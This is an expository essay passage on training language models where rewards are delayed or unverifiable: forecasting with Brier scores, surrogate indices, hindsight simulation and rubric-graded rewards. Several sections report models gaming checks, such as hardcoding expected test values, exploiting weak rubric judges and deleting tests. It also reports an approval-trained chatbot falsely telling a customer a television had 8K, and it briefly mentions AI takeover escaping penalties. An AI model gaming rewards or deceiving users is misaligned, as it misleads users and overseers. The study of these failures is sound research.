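Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, goes further. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, in November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also describes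 asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when he asks it to fix that one, it brings back the first.

He suspects that the choice of environments hides the problem. Developers want good benchmark results when they release a model, so they build environments that resemble the benchmarks. Scores then rise because the model has practised similar tasks, and an outsider may mistake the higher scores for general ability.

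Later figures are evidence against at least the bug example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models succeeded in 76 per cent of the company's staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like. However, another Claude model judged whether the sessions succeeded, and all of them were in software, the field with the most training environments.

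Both sides can explain why laboratories keep building more training environments. Patel asked Amodei why anyone would teach a model to use the messaging program Slack if it could soon learn such skills as it worked. Amodei's view is that each environment adds variety and the particular skill hardly matters. A sceptic could say that laboratories build an environment for Slack because models did not learn to use it from training on other tasks.

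Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". He also sees the laboratories' models becoming less alike, as some developers concentrate on coding and others on business or consumer tasks. If practice on any broad set of tasks produced the same general skill, the choice of tasks should matter less as training grows. But Scale AI profits from demand for new training environments, which would fall if a few were enough.

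Patel also draws on a remark by Amodei, who told him that a model trained on short stretches of text may do worse on long ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office tasks to building a business if it doesn't carry over from short text to long. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. It concerned how much text a model can handle at once, a narrower question than whether it can plan.

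### Research taste

The objection is strongest for research taste, the ability to judge which problems are worth working on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The researcher who ran the comparison of twelve models mentioned earlier describes a common version, which holds that even peer review often cannot establish how important an idea is, and only years of use can. On this view, scores from model judges, human preferences or simulated research would miss an idea's importance, so no training loop could teach taste.

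Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods could produce taste, but also suggests that it may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The company took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's own choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

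Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent figure does not mean that the model has better taste than the company's researchers. The rise between models is more informative and suggests that judgment about the next hour or two can improve, but the objection is about choices that take years to prove right. The comparison also does not show what caused the rise, since successive models differ in pretraining as well as in practice tasks.

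The twelve-model comparison is evidence against a different part of the objection, the impression that models are making no progress on such work. The researcher asked each model to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate between AI systems. In that experiment, a small program acts as the judge and learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player chooses its moves by searching ahead through the possible moves that could follow. The researcher gave every model three attempts and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

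| Models, oldest first | What their attempts achieved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on the digit recogniser and soon got lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the recogniser correctly but failed elsewhere, for example in training it on a few pixels |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Got the logic wrong or left placeholders for the hard parts |
| o1 | Built a genuine search and debate in one attempt of three |
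| GPT-4.1, o3 | Looked mostly right, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Mostly succeeded, and GPT-5.6 did so in all three attempts |

One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help its opponent. An attempt with that mistake fails a pass-or-fail test, just as GPT-3's attempt did. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed that test, so the ability seems to arrive all at once. But models had been improving since GPT-3.5 when measured by the number of requirements they met.

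A model may likewise be getting better at proposing research ideas even while a scientist rejects every one. This is only a possibility, because the exercise covers a single task that is mostly coding. The researcher could write 14 requirements because the experiment already existed and its correct form was known. Nobody has such a list for a research direction whose value will take ten years to become clear. The exercise therefore weakens the inference from "still not useful" to "not improving", but it does not solve the problem of delayed feedback.

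### Skill without good aims

Few people dispute the weak version of this view, which is that practice on checkable tasks improves some other work. Rane accepts it but stresses the limits. The strong version is that enough such practice would make a model expert at nearly everything, including tasks that no developer could score.

Even the strong version of this view is only about skill. A model that has learned to plan, compare options and persist can use those abilities to find the engineer the best job or to write whatever her rater will approve. Douglas mentions that models in training sometimes pass software tests by writing the expected values into the program instead of solving the problem, and persistence helps with that too. Whether honesty also carries over is a separate question, and showing that competence does would not answer it.

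Skill also does not settle disputes about values. Better reasoning could improve the factual parts of the engineer's advice, but mathematics could not determine how much she should value security.

### Observations that would decide between the predictions

Transfer can be expressed as a ratio. Take the improvement on each kind of task as a share of the distance to expert level, then divide:

transfer ratio = improvement on unscored tasks ÷ improvement on scored tasks

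Suppose training on code raises a model's coding score from 40 to 70, where experts score 90. The model has closed 30 of the 50 points between it and the experts, or 0.6 of the gap. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer rate its career advice at 50 before the training and 53 after, and they rate good human advisers at 80. Here the model has closed 3 of 30 points, or 0.1 of the gap. The ratio of the career advice gain to the coding gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17.

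A ratio near 1 would favour the strong version, and one near 0 would favour Sutskever's view. The trend would be just as informative, because Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 implies that the ratio will rise as developers add environments, even on tasks unlike any of them. If the ratio stays flat while the number of environments grows a hundredfold, or if models improve only in the fields their developers chose to train them in, the case for uneven ability becomes much stronger. Testing this requires controlled experiments in which only the scored tasks change, so products like Deep Research cannot serve as evidence.

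Ratings of career advice measure approval, which may not reflect whether the advice worked. But an outcome that arrives too late for training can still be used for testing, because a test requires waiting only once. A laboratory could have models and experienced scientists rank the same research proposals, fund a random selection of them, and check five years later whose rankings more accurately predicted the projects' success.

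## The view that outcomes can be recovered by waiting, experiment or simulation

Employers, hospitals and betting markets already hold records of millions of past decisions and events, and a developer can train a model on them without waiting, by hiding the results until the model has answered. On this view, many tasks look unverifiable only because nobody has had the patience to collect the outcomes or has designed a way to compare them. The engineer's career, for instance, will produce payslips, job changes and survey answers that someone could gather.

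Developers can score forecasts of past events, predict late results from early indicators, compare people who received different advice, or simulate the effects of advice. These methods address delayed outcomes and unobserved alternatives, but not disagreements about values.

### Scoring forecasts of past events

Suppose a model gives a probability p that an event will happen. Let y be 1 if the event then happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

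(p − y)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A model that always answers 0.5 pays 0.25 every time.

If the true chance of the event is q, the average cost of forecasting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best average score, by their own estimate, only when they report the probability they believe. Like a score that counts the miners saved, a proper score is calculated from facts but can be used to train a model to act well on the evidence.

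A developer can avoid waiting by using events that happened after the model's pretraining data ends but before today. The outcomes are already on record but should not be in the pretraining data. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date before betting was due to close and collected news headlines from before that date. A model with 14 billion parameters was given the headlines and produced a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It was trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the answers.

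On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model scored 0.215. After training that included another 100,000 automatically written questions, a combination of seven of the model's forecasts scored 0.190. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the betting market scored 0.151. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

A proper score was not enough to produce honest probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. When Turtel and colleagues used GRPO without further safeguards, 39.3 per cent of the forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share in those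 ranges was 7.9 per cent.

Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 better on average. But dividing by the spread of the two scores makes the gap between them the same size whether or not the event happens. Training then depends only on how often each forecast scores better, which favours the forecast of 1 because it does so nine times in ten.

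### How far forecasting has improved

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Future-as-Label*. Software generated questions from news reports, and a separate language model read later news to determine the outcomes. After training on 5,120 questions, a model with 32 billion parameters improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people. A model about seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. The smaller model's starting score was barely better than always answering 0.5, so some of its gain may have come from correcting badly chosen probabilities rather than better foresight.

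Thinking Machines' March 2026 post *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* used a different scale, on which always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training on about 10,000 questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. However, the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model may have learned about events that had a bearing on the test.

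In these experiments, the model was given its evidence, whereas *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search a dated news archive for itself. *AlphaBet* also had the model forecast each event from several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for every possible outcome. With only one date per event, the trained model reached 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

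Ye and colleagues tested what the model had learned by giving other models the articles that the trained model had found. Those models forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, than they did with the untrained model's articles. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, a skill that a career adviser also needs. The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd.

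Good training questions are hard to produce, even though news stories are plentiful. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated from news made a model worse, but a carefully selected set was useful for training. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on forecasting also made the model's confidence more accurate on tests of factual and scientific knowledge.

Developers can also train models on events whose outcomes are not yet known, if those events resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes eight consecutive days of such training, with a new version of the model saved each day. The researchers tested all the versions on the same 500 questions and found that training improved the forecasts.

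A developer who wants to train a model on what happened ten years after a piece of career advice can use past cases, but only if the model has not already been trained on text from those ten years. Such a model could learn from older books and web pages, but its training data would include nothing about the current labour market. The experiments with resolved forecasts have mostly covered days, weeks or months, so they do not show that the method would work for outcomes that take a decade.

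### Leaks from the future

If a model's training data extends past the date when a question was resolved, the model may recall the answer instead of forecasting it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023.

The choice of question can also reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025, and only on questions that already have answers, can deduce that the answer is no. In one dataset they examined, at least 10 per cent of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.

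Search engines leak information about later events in less obvious ways. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January to September 2024 and found one dated January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page in such a search were old, the ranking would still reflect later events.

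Small leaks can have large effects on scores. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), where lower scores are better, a model scored 0.24 with clean documents, no better than with no documents, and 0.108 with documents that strongly leaked the answer. In *ForecastGym* (2026), one model using a search provider's date filter scored 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market did on live evidence.

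Stricter filtering helps, but *OracleProto* (2026) still found leaks in 137 of 10,000 search results after filtering. A model may read dozens of results for each question, so it could still come across a leaked answer. If the attempts that find leaked answers score best, the model learns to look for leaks, which will not exist when someone asks it about events that have not happened yet.

Training on outcomes also leaves the model's explanations unchecked. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for predicting the one outcome that occurred can produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), some developers therefore add rubrics for the research process, but the score then depends partly on a grader's approval again.

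### Forecasts whose condition never comes true

To advise the engineer, a model needs two forecasts: how likely she is to be in work a year from now if she joins the startup, and how likely if she stays. Each is a conditional forecast, and its cost is

c × (p − y)²

where c is 1 if the condition comes true and 0 if it doesn't. If she stays, the forecast about joining costs nothing, whether it was 0.05 or 0.95. There is no result y to compare it with. Turtel and colleagues avoid the problem by using only events "guaranteed to resolve".

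The developer could train on the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true, but people who choose to join startups may differ from those who stay. Also, if a model is wrongly pessimistic about startups, people who act on its forecasts will not join them, so the developer will rarely be able to test its worst forecasts.

### Early indicators in place of late results

A doctor testing a drug for high blood pressure can measure patients' blood pressure within weeks, long before it is clear whether the drug prevents heart attacks. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed a general version of this shortcut, the surrogate index, which combines several early indicators into a single prediction of the long-term outcome.

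For career advice, it could work like this:

1. The developer finds old records that contain people's circumstances X, early indicators S such as job satisfaction after three months, and their well-being Y five years later.
2. From these records, the developer estimates μ(S, X), the average later well-being of people with given early indicators and circumstances.
3. In a new trial, the developer gives the advice to a random half of the participants and measures S after three months.
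4. The developer replaces each person's unknown Y with μ(S, X) and compares the two halves.

The estimated effect of the advice is

average of μ(S, X) with the advice − average of μ(S, X) without it

Suppose the old records show that people whose satisfaction is s after three months have an average well-being of 2 + 0.6s after five years. If the advice raises average satisfaction at three months from 5 to 6, it raises the index, which is the predicted five-year well-being, from 5 to 5.6. After three months, the developer can therefore estimate the five-year effect as 0.6.

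*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the calculation. First, who gets the advice must be as good as random once X is taken into account. Second, the early indicators, S, must capture every way the advice affects the late result, Y, so that knowing who got the advice doesn't help predict Y once S and X are known. Third, the link between the early indicators and the late result must be the same in the old records as in the new trial.

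The second assumption would fail for the engineer's startup. She might be happier after three months because the work is exciting, while the forged invoices that will ruin the company are still hidden. Adding indicators makes the assumption easier to believe, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, but it doesn't remove a hidden common cause. If cheerful people report high satisfaction both early and late, the old records will exaggerate how much an early improvement lasts. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early indicator but harms the late result.

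Online companies have tested such shortcuts more than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

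Early results sometimes differ from later ones, which matters for advice. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without several of its quality measures, including one against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A model trained on the first month's results would have learned to recommend clickbait.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* also describes how trying to raise an indicator directly can make it less useful. If users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company might send everyone a notification every seven days. That would raise activity on day 7 but could break its link to activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the reward, including such shortcuts, so an index that is good enough for comparing two finished products may be a poor reward for training.

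Sometimes the index clearly beats a cruder shortcut. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index's estimates with actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two were indistinguishable. Choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. But revenue is easy to record, and a company can wait 18 months to check its index. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking the shortcut.

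### Randomising advice and reweighting old records

The most direct way to learn the effects of advice is to assign it at random, as a British trial of chatbot advice did. Software makes such experiments easy to run. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, though most are far shorter than a career. Because nobody should receive bad advice for the sake of an experiment, a developer could randomise only between answers that a careful adviser would defend.

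Old records can sometimes serve the same purpose if they show how likely each person was to get each piece of advice. Suppose an adviser saw 200 people, half of whom had savings. The adviser told 80 per cent of those with savings to change jobs, but only 20 per cent of the others. The table gives invented figures for their average well-being a year later.

| Group | Advised to move | Advised to stay |
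|---|---|---|
| 100 people with savings | 80 people, average 7 | 20 people, average 6 |
| 100 people without savings | 20 people, average 3 | 80 people, average 4 |

Well-being averaged 6.2 among the people the adviser told to move and 4.4 among the rest, so moving appeared to help by 1.8 points. But most of the first group had savings. The advice to move raised well-being by one point among people with savings and lowered it by one point among the others, so its average effect was zero.

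Reweighting corrects for this by weighting each person by 1 divided by the probability of the advice they received. A person without savings had a 20 per cent chance of being told to move, so each one who received that advice counts as 1 ÷ 0.2, or five people. A person with savings who received the same advice counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 people. After reweighting, both columns average 5, so the false benefit disappears.

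The same method can estimate how a new model would have done with the old adviser's clients:

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ

Here person i had circumstances xᵢ, received advice aᵢ and had outcome yᵢ. The old adviser gave that advice with probability e, the new model would give it with probability π, and n is the number of people. Suppose the new model always tells people with savings to move and everyone else to stay. The formula gives 5.5 for this policy, compared with the old adviser's 5.3. A developer could therefore train a model towards a better policy that nobody had yet used.

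The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The developer knows the probabilities e or can estimate them well.
- The records include everything that influenced both the advice and the outcome.
- The old adviser sometimes gave each piece of advice that the new model might give to each kind of person.
- One person's advice does not affect another person's outcome.

Randomisation by the developer ensures that the first two assumptions hold, but they are much less safe with ordinary records. If the adviser told clients who sounded confident to move and did not record their confidence, that confidence may account for some of their later success. The last assumption can fail even in a trial, for instance if the model's advice leads thousands of people to apply for the same few jobs.

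The third assumption is a particular problem for language models. If the adviser never told anyone without savings to move, the records contain nothing about what would have happened, and the formula would divide by zero. If the adviser told one in a hundred such clients to move, that client counts as a hundred people, so one lucky or unlucky career can dominate the estimate.

The problem is much worse for a written answer, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a new model gives each of 300 pieces a probability only 2 per cent higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.02 to the power of 300, or about 380. In practice, the developer has to sort answers into a few types, such as "move", "stay" and "find out more first". The developer can then train the model to choose better among the types, but can't determine whether one way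 of explaining the choice is better than another.

Both approaches recover only average effects, and they leave the delay in place except where old records already contain the late results.

### Simulating hindsight

A developer who can't wait for the outcome and has no suitable record can use software to simulate what happens next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a judge sees a simulated consequence of each answer before deciding which answer was better.

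Their argument turns on whose expectations determine the score. Let U be the total benefit a user gets from what happens after a conversation, with later benefits counting for less. The foresight value is

average U, using the user's beliefs after the conversation

The hindsight value is

average U, using the predictions of a world model

A world model predicts what will happen, and here it must not base its predictions on what the chatbot told the user. Ordinary approval at the end of a conversation reflects the foresight value, which is how well the user expects things to turn out. A chatbot can raise this value by making the user too optimistic.

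Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 and buying one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely convinces the customer that a set is 95 per cent likely to have 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. If a world model puts the chance at 10 per cent regardless of what the chatbot said, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and the lie does not raise it.

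The training procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to two shop chatbots.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three products or leaves.
3. The world model reveals a consequence, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement.
4. A judge who has seen the conversations and the consequences picks the better service.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

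In the shopping test, the chatbot could see every product's features and the customer could not. Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger language model playing the customer, the judge and the world. Their scores ignored the customer's satisfaction. Leaving without buying scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a product that met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions met the requirement at $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one 0.77.

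When chatbots were trained on approval given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell. In one version of the experiment, the final satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average utility was −0.71, so customers would on average have done better to leave the shop. One chatbot told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the information it had been given listed the resolution as not specified, and the customer bought it.

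With simulated hindsight, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but utility was 0.18, much better than −0.71 though still far from the maximum of 1. When the small chatbot's own model served as the world model, utility was 0.12, so the method did not depend entirely on a stronger simulator. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

They then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants asked about products, received answers that one of the chatbots had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirement. Buyers could then return it.

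| Average result | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot.

The effects also reached tasks outside shopping, although the models had trained only on shopping conversations. On a group of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate approval 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight 0.50. In a privacy test, the hindsight model refused 71 per cent of requests for private information, the original 62 per cent and the immediate-approval model 58 per cent. On a measure of how far answers shift to suit the user's preferences, where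 lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, the original 0.685 and the immediate-approval model 0.700. All three results favour hindsight, though the last difference is small.

### What a simulator can leave out

One failure in the shopping test came from showing the judge too little. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The purchase met the rack requirement, and the simulated consequence included no information about the products the customer hadn't bought. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that showed the judge everything, which is possible only with a simulator or a complete list of products.

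Simulated customers also have to behave like real ones. Liang and colleagues tested this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The simulated judge agreed with the majority's preference in all ten, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's with 95 per cent accuracy. This is encouraging for shopping, but ten short purchases are little evidence that a simulation can predict how someone will feel after changing careers.

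Looking further ahead brings its own difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees N steps into the future can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R ÷ (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible benefits at each step and γ is how much a benefit keeps its value when it comes one step later. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, looking 50 steps ahead brings this limit below 0.05. If γ is 0.99, as it might be for someone who cares about the distant future, the simulation needs about 750 steps. The limit covers only what happens after the simulation stops, so it gives no protection against mistakes made along the way.

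Such mistakes were rare in the shop because the consequence could be looked up in a product list. For the engineer, the simulator would have to predict whether the startup survives. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a prediction that does not depend on what it says. But it can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator gives too much weight to audited accounts, it will show the judge happy careers at companies with forged invoices.

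### Whether failures come to light in time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have debated how often developers need elaborate methods like these. Carlsmith expects AI work to be hard to judge in many fields, which he finds somewhat comforting because companies will then have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. He accepts that a long-run measure such as profit can eventually show whether a business strategy worked, but he thinks such measures are hard to train on because the results are slow to arrive and few in number.

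Byrnes thinks most bad work becomes obvious from its results. If a model cheats on a programming task by deleting the tests, the program still doesn't work, and people notice. A company with a poor head of marketing notices that it has no new customers. For Byrnes, the hard cases are those where failure comes late and is catastrophic, as in bridge design or research on keeping AI systems under control.

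He also denies that an AI system must train on long projects to complete them. People reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. He imagines giving a system $100,000 and promising a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner then waits a year before granting the reward, while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. If the system can plan ahead and wants the reward, it has a reason to do the job well, so the owner does not have to judge each step.

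Carlsmith summarised Byrnes's position and asked him whether the summary was right. It said that the arrangement would work for much ordinary business but not for keeping AI under control, because nobody could penalise a system after it had taken over. Byrnes likewise expects the arrangement to make money only until such a catastrophe.

His argument does not make slow outcomes easier to train on. He assumes that the system can already plan over years, a skill the laboratories hope will carry over from shorter tasks. Noticing a failure also does not reveal which decision caused it. When a company loses its customers, the cause may be a poor head of marketing or a recession that hurt the company despite a good one.

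## The view that alignment must rest on approval, given by better judges

Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers and users intend. Practice on other tasks may give a model the skill to write a eulogy, but it does not determine how honest the eulogy should be, and neither does any record of outcomes. On one influential view, that guidance has to come from someone's approval, and progress depends on making the judges better. The argument has four steps:

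1. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer it trains on.
2. On some tasks no fact can supply the score, because the fact arrives too late or because no fact settles the question.
3. A score that no fact supplies has to come from someone's judgment.
4. Developers must therefore score such answers by approval, and they can improve the scores only by improving the judges.

The alignment researcher Leike (2024) starts from a similar position in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He describes the problem as sorting answers into good and bad when nobody has the correct labels, and asks how AI systems can help people sort them.

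### From "no fact in time" to "approval alone"

The argument is weaker when an outcome is only delayed, because a developer can test judges on past cases even if no fact is available yet for the answer under review. Suppose two raters read 500 career decisions from ten years ago and predict which of the people were still in work five years later. If one is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the developer can give the second rater more say over new answers. The new scores are still approval, but they are weighted by each rater's accuracy on the past cases.

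Leike describes a test for judges that doesn't need old outcomes. The developer takes an answer of unknown quality and plants a flaw in it. The altered version is very likely worse, so a good judge should prefer the original. He warns that natural-looking flaws are hard to make, and that a judge who catches planted flaws may still miss the ones that models produce.

The argument is stronger when no fact settles the question. A developer could test whether a judge reads carefully by planting a wrong name in the father's eulogy, but no similar test could show whether the drinking belongs in the speech. A model can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the user, as with the engineer and her job security. But the developer must still decide that asking is better than assuming, which is also a judgment.

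So the argument supports a role for approval in alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment must rest on approval alone. How far alignment can rely on approval depends on the methods for collecting and improving that approval.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

Most reward models learn from comparisons. The model gives each of two answers a score, r₁ and r₂, and a formula turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers answer 1:

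P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer one of two replies to the panicking speaker, the best fit scores that reply about one point higher.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102, so comparisons can show that one reply is better but not that either is good. The formula also treats disagreement as a small difference in quality. If half the annotators want the eulogy to mention the drinking and half want it left out, the two versions get the same score, just as they would if no annotator had a preference.

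*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that reward models often overfit to superficial features and need large numbers of comparisons. For example, if annotators tend to choose longer answers because those contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and reinforcement learning will then produce padding.

### Scoring with a rubric

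A rubric states the standard openly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with a separate rubric for each question. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that misses only the second criterion scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. A verifier is the special case in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key.

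One of their rubrics concerns a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Leaving aside a small penalty item, the rubric has six criteria worth 22 points in total. An answer that calculated 780 correctly and recommended all of it at once could lose the 12 points that depend on the reduced dose and still score 0.45. An answer that only warned against correcting too fast would earn 4 points and score 0.18. Under these weights, a dangerous answer can score higher than a vague but safe one.

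Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Training with rubrics beat training on the judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from a model learning to give answers that this judge marks highly.

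A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench questions separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of having a good answer to compare with.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
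| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and combining the two helped most. So the advantage of rubrics depends partly on somebody already knowing what a good answer looks like. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues found less brittle than adding up fixed weights.

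### How models game a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same GPT-4o-mini as the judge while training a model on medical and scientific questions, and had a panel of three much stronger models re-mark the model's answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had just begun to give credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. On the medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, so most of the model's apparent late progress was credit that the panel would have refused.

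The judge repeatedly accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or passed answers that were on the right topic but made a different point. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made these kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. With that judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine.

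Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be checked without an outside panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable the same answers would have been without it. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, at about the time the panel's marks peaked, while the training judge's marks kept rising. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training.

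The evidence so far supports the call for better judges, but training with a good judge can still make a model worse if the rubric is incomplete. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of medical questions, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

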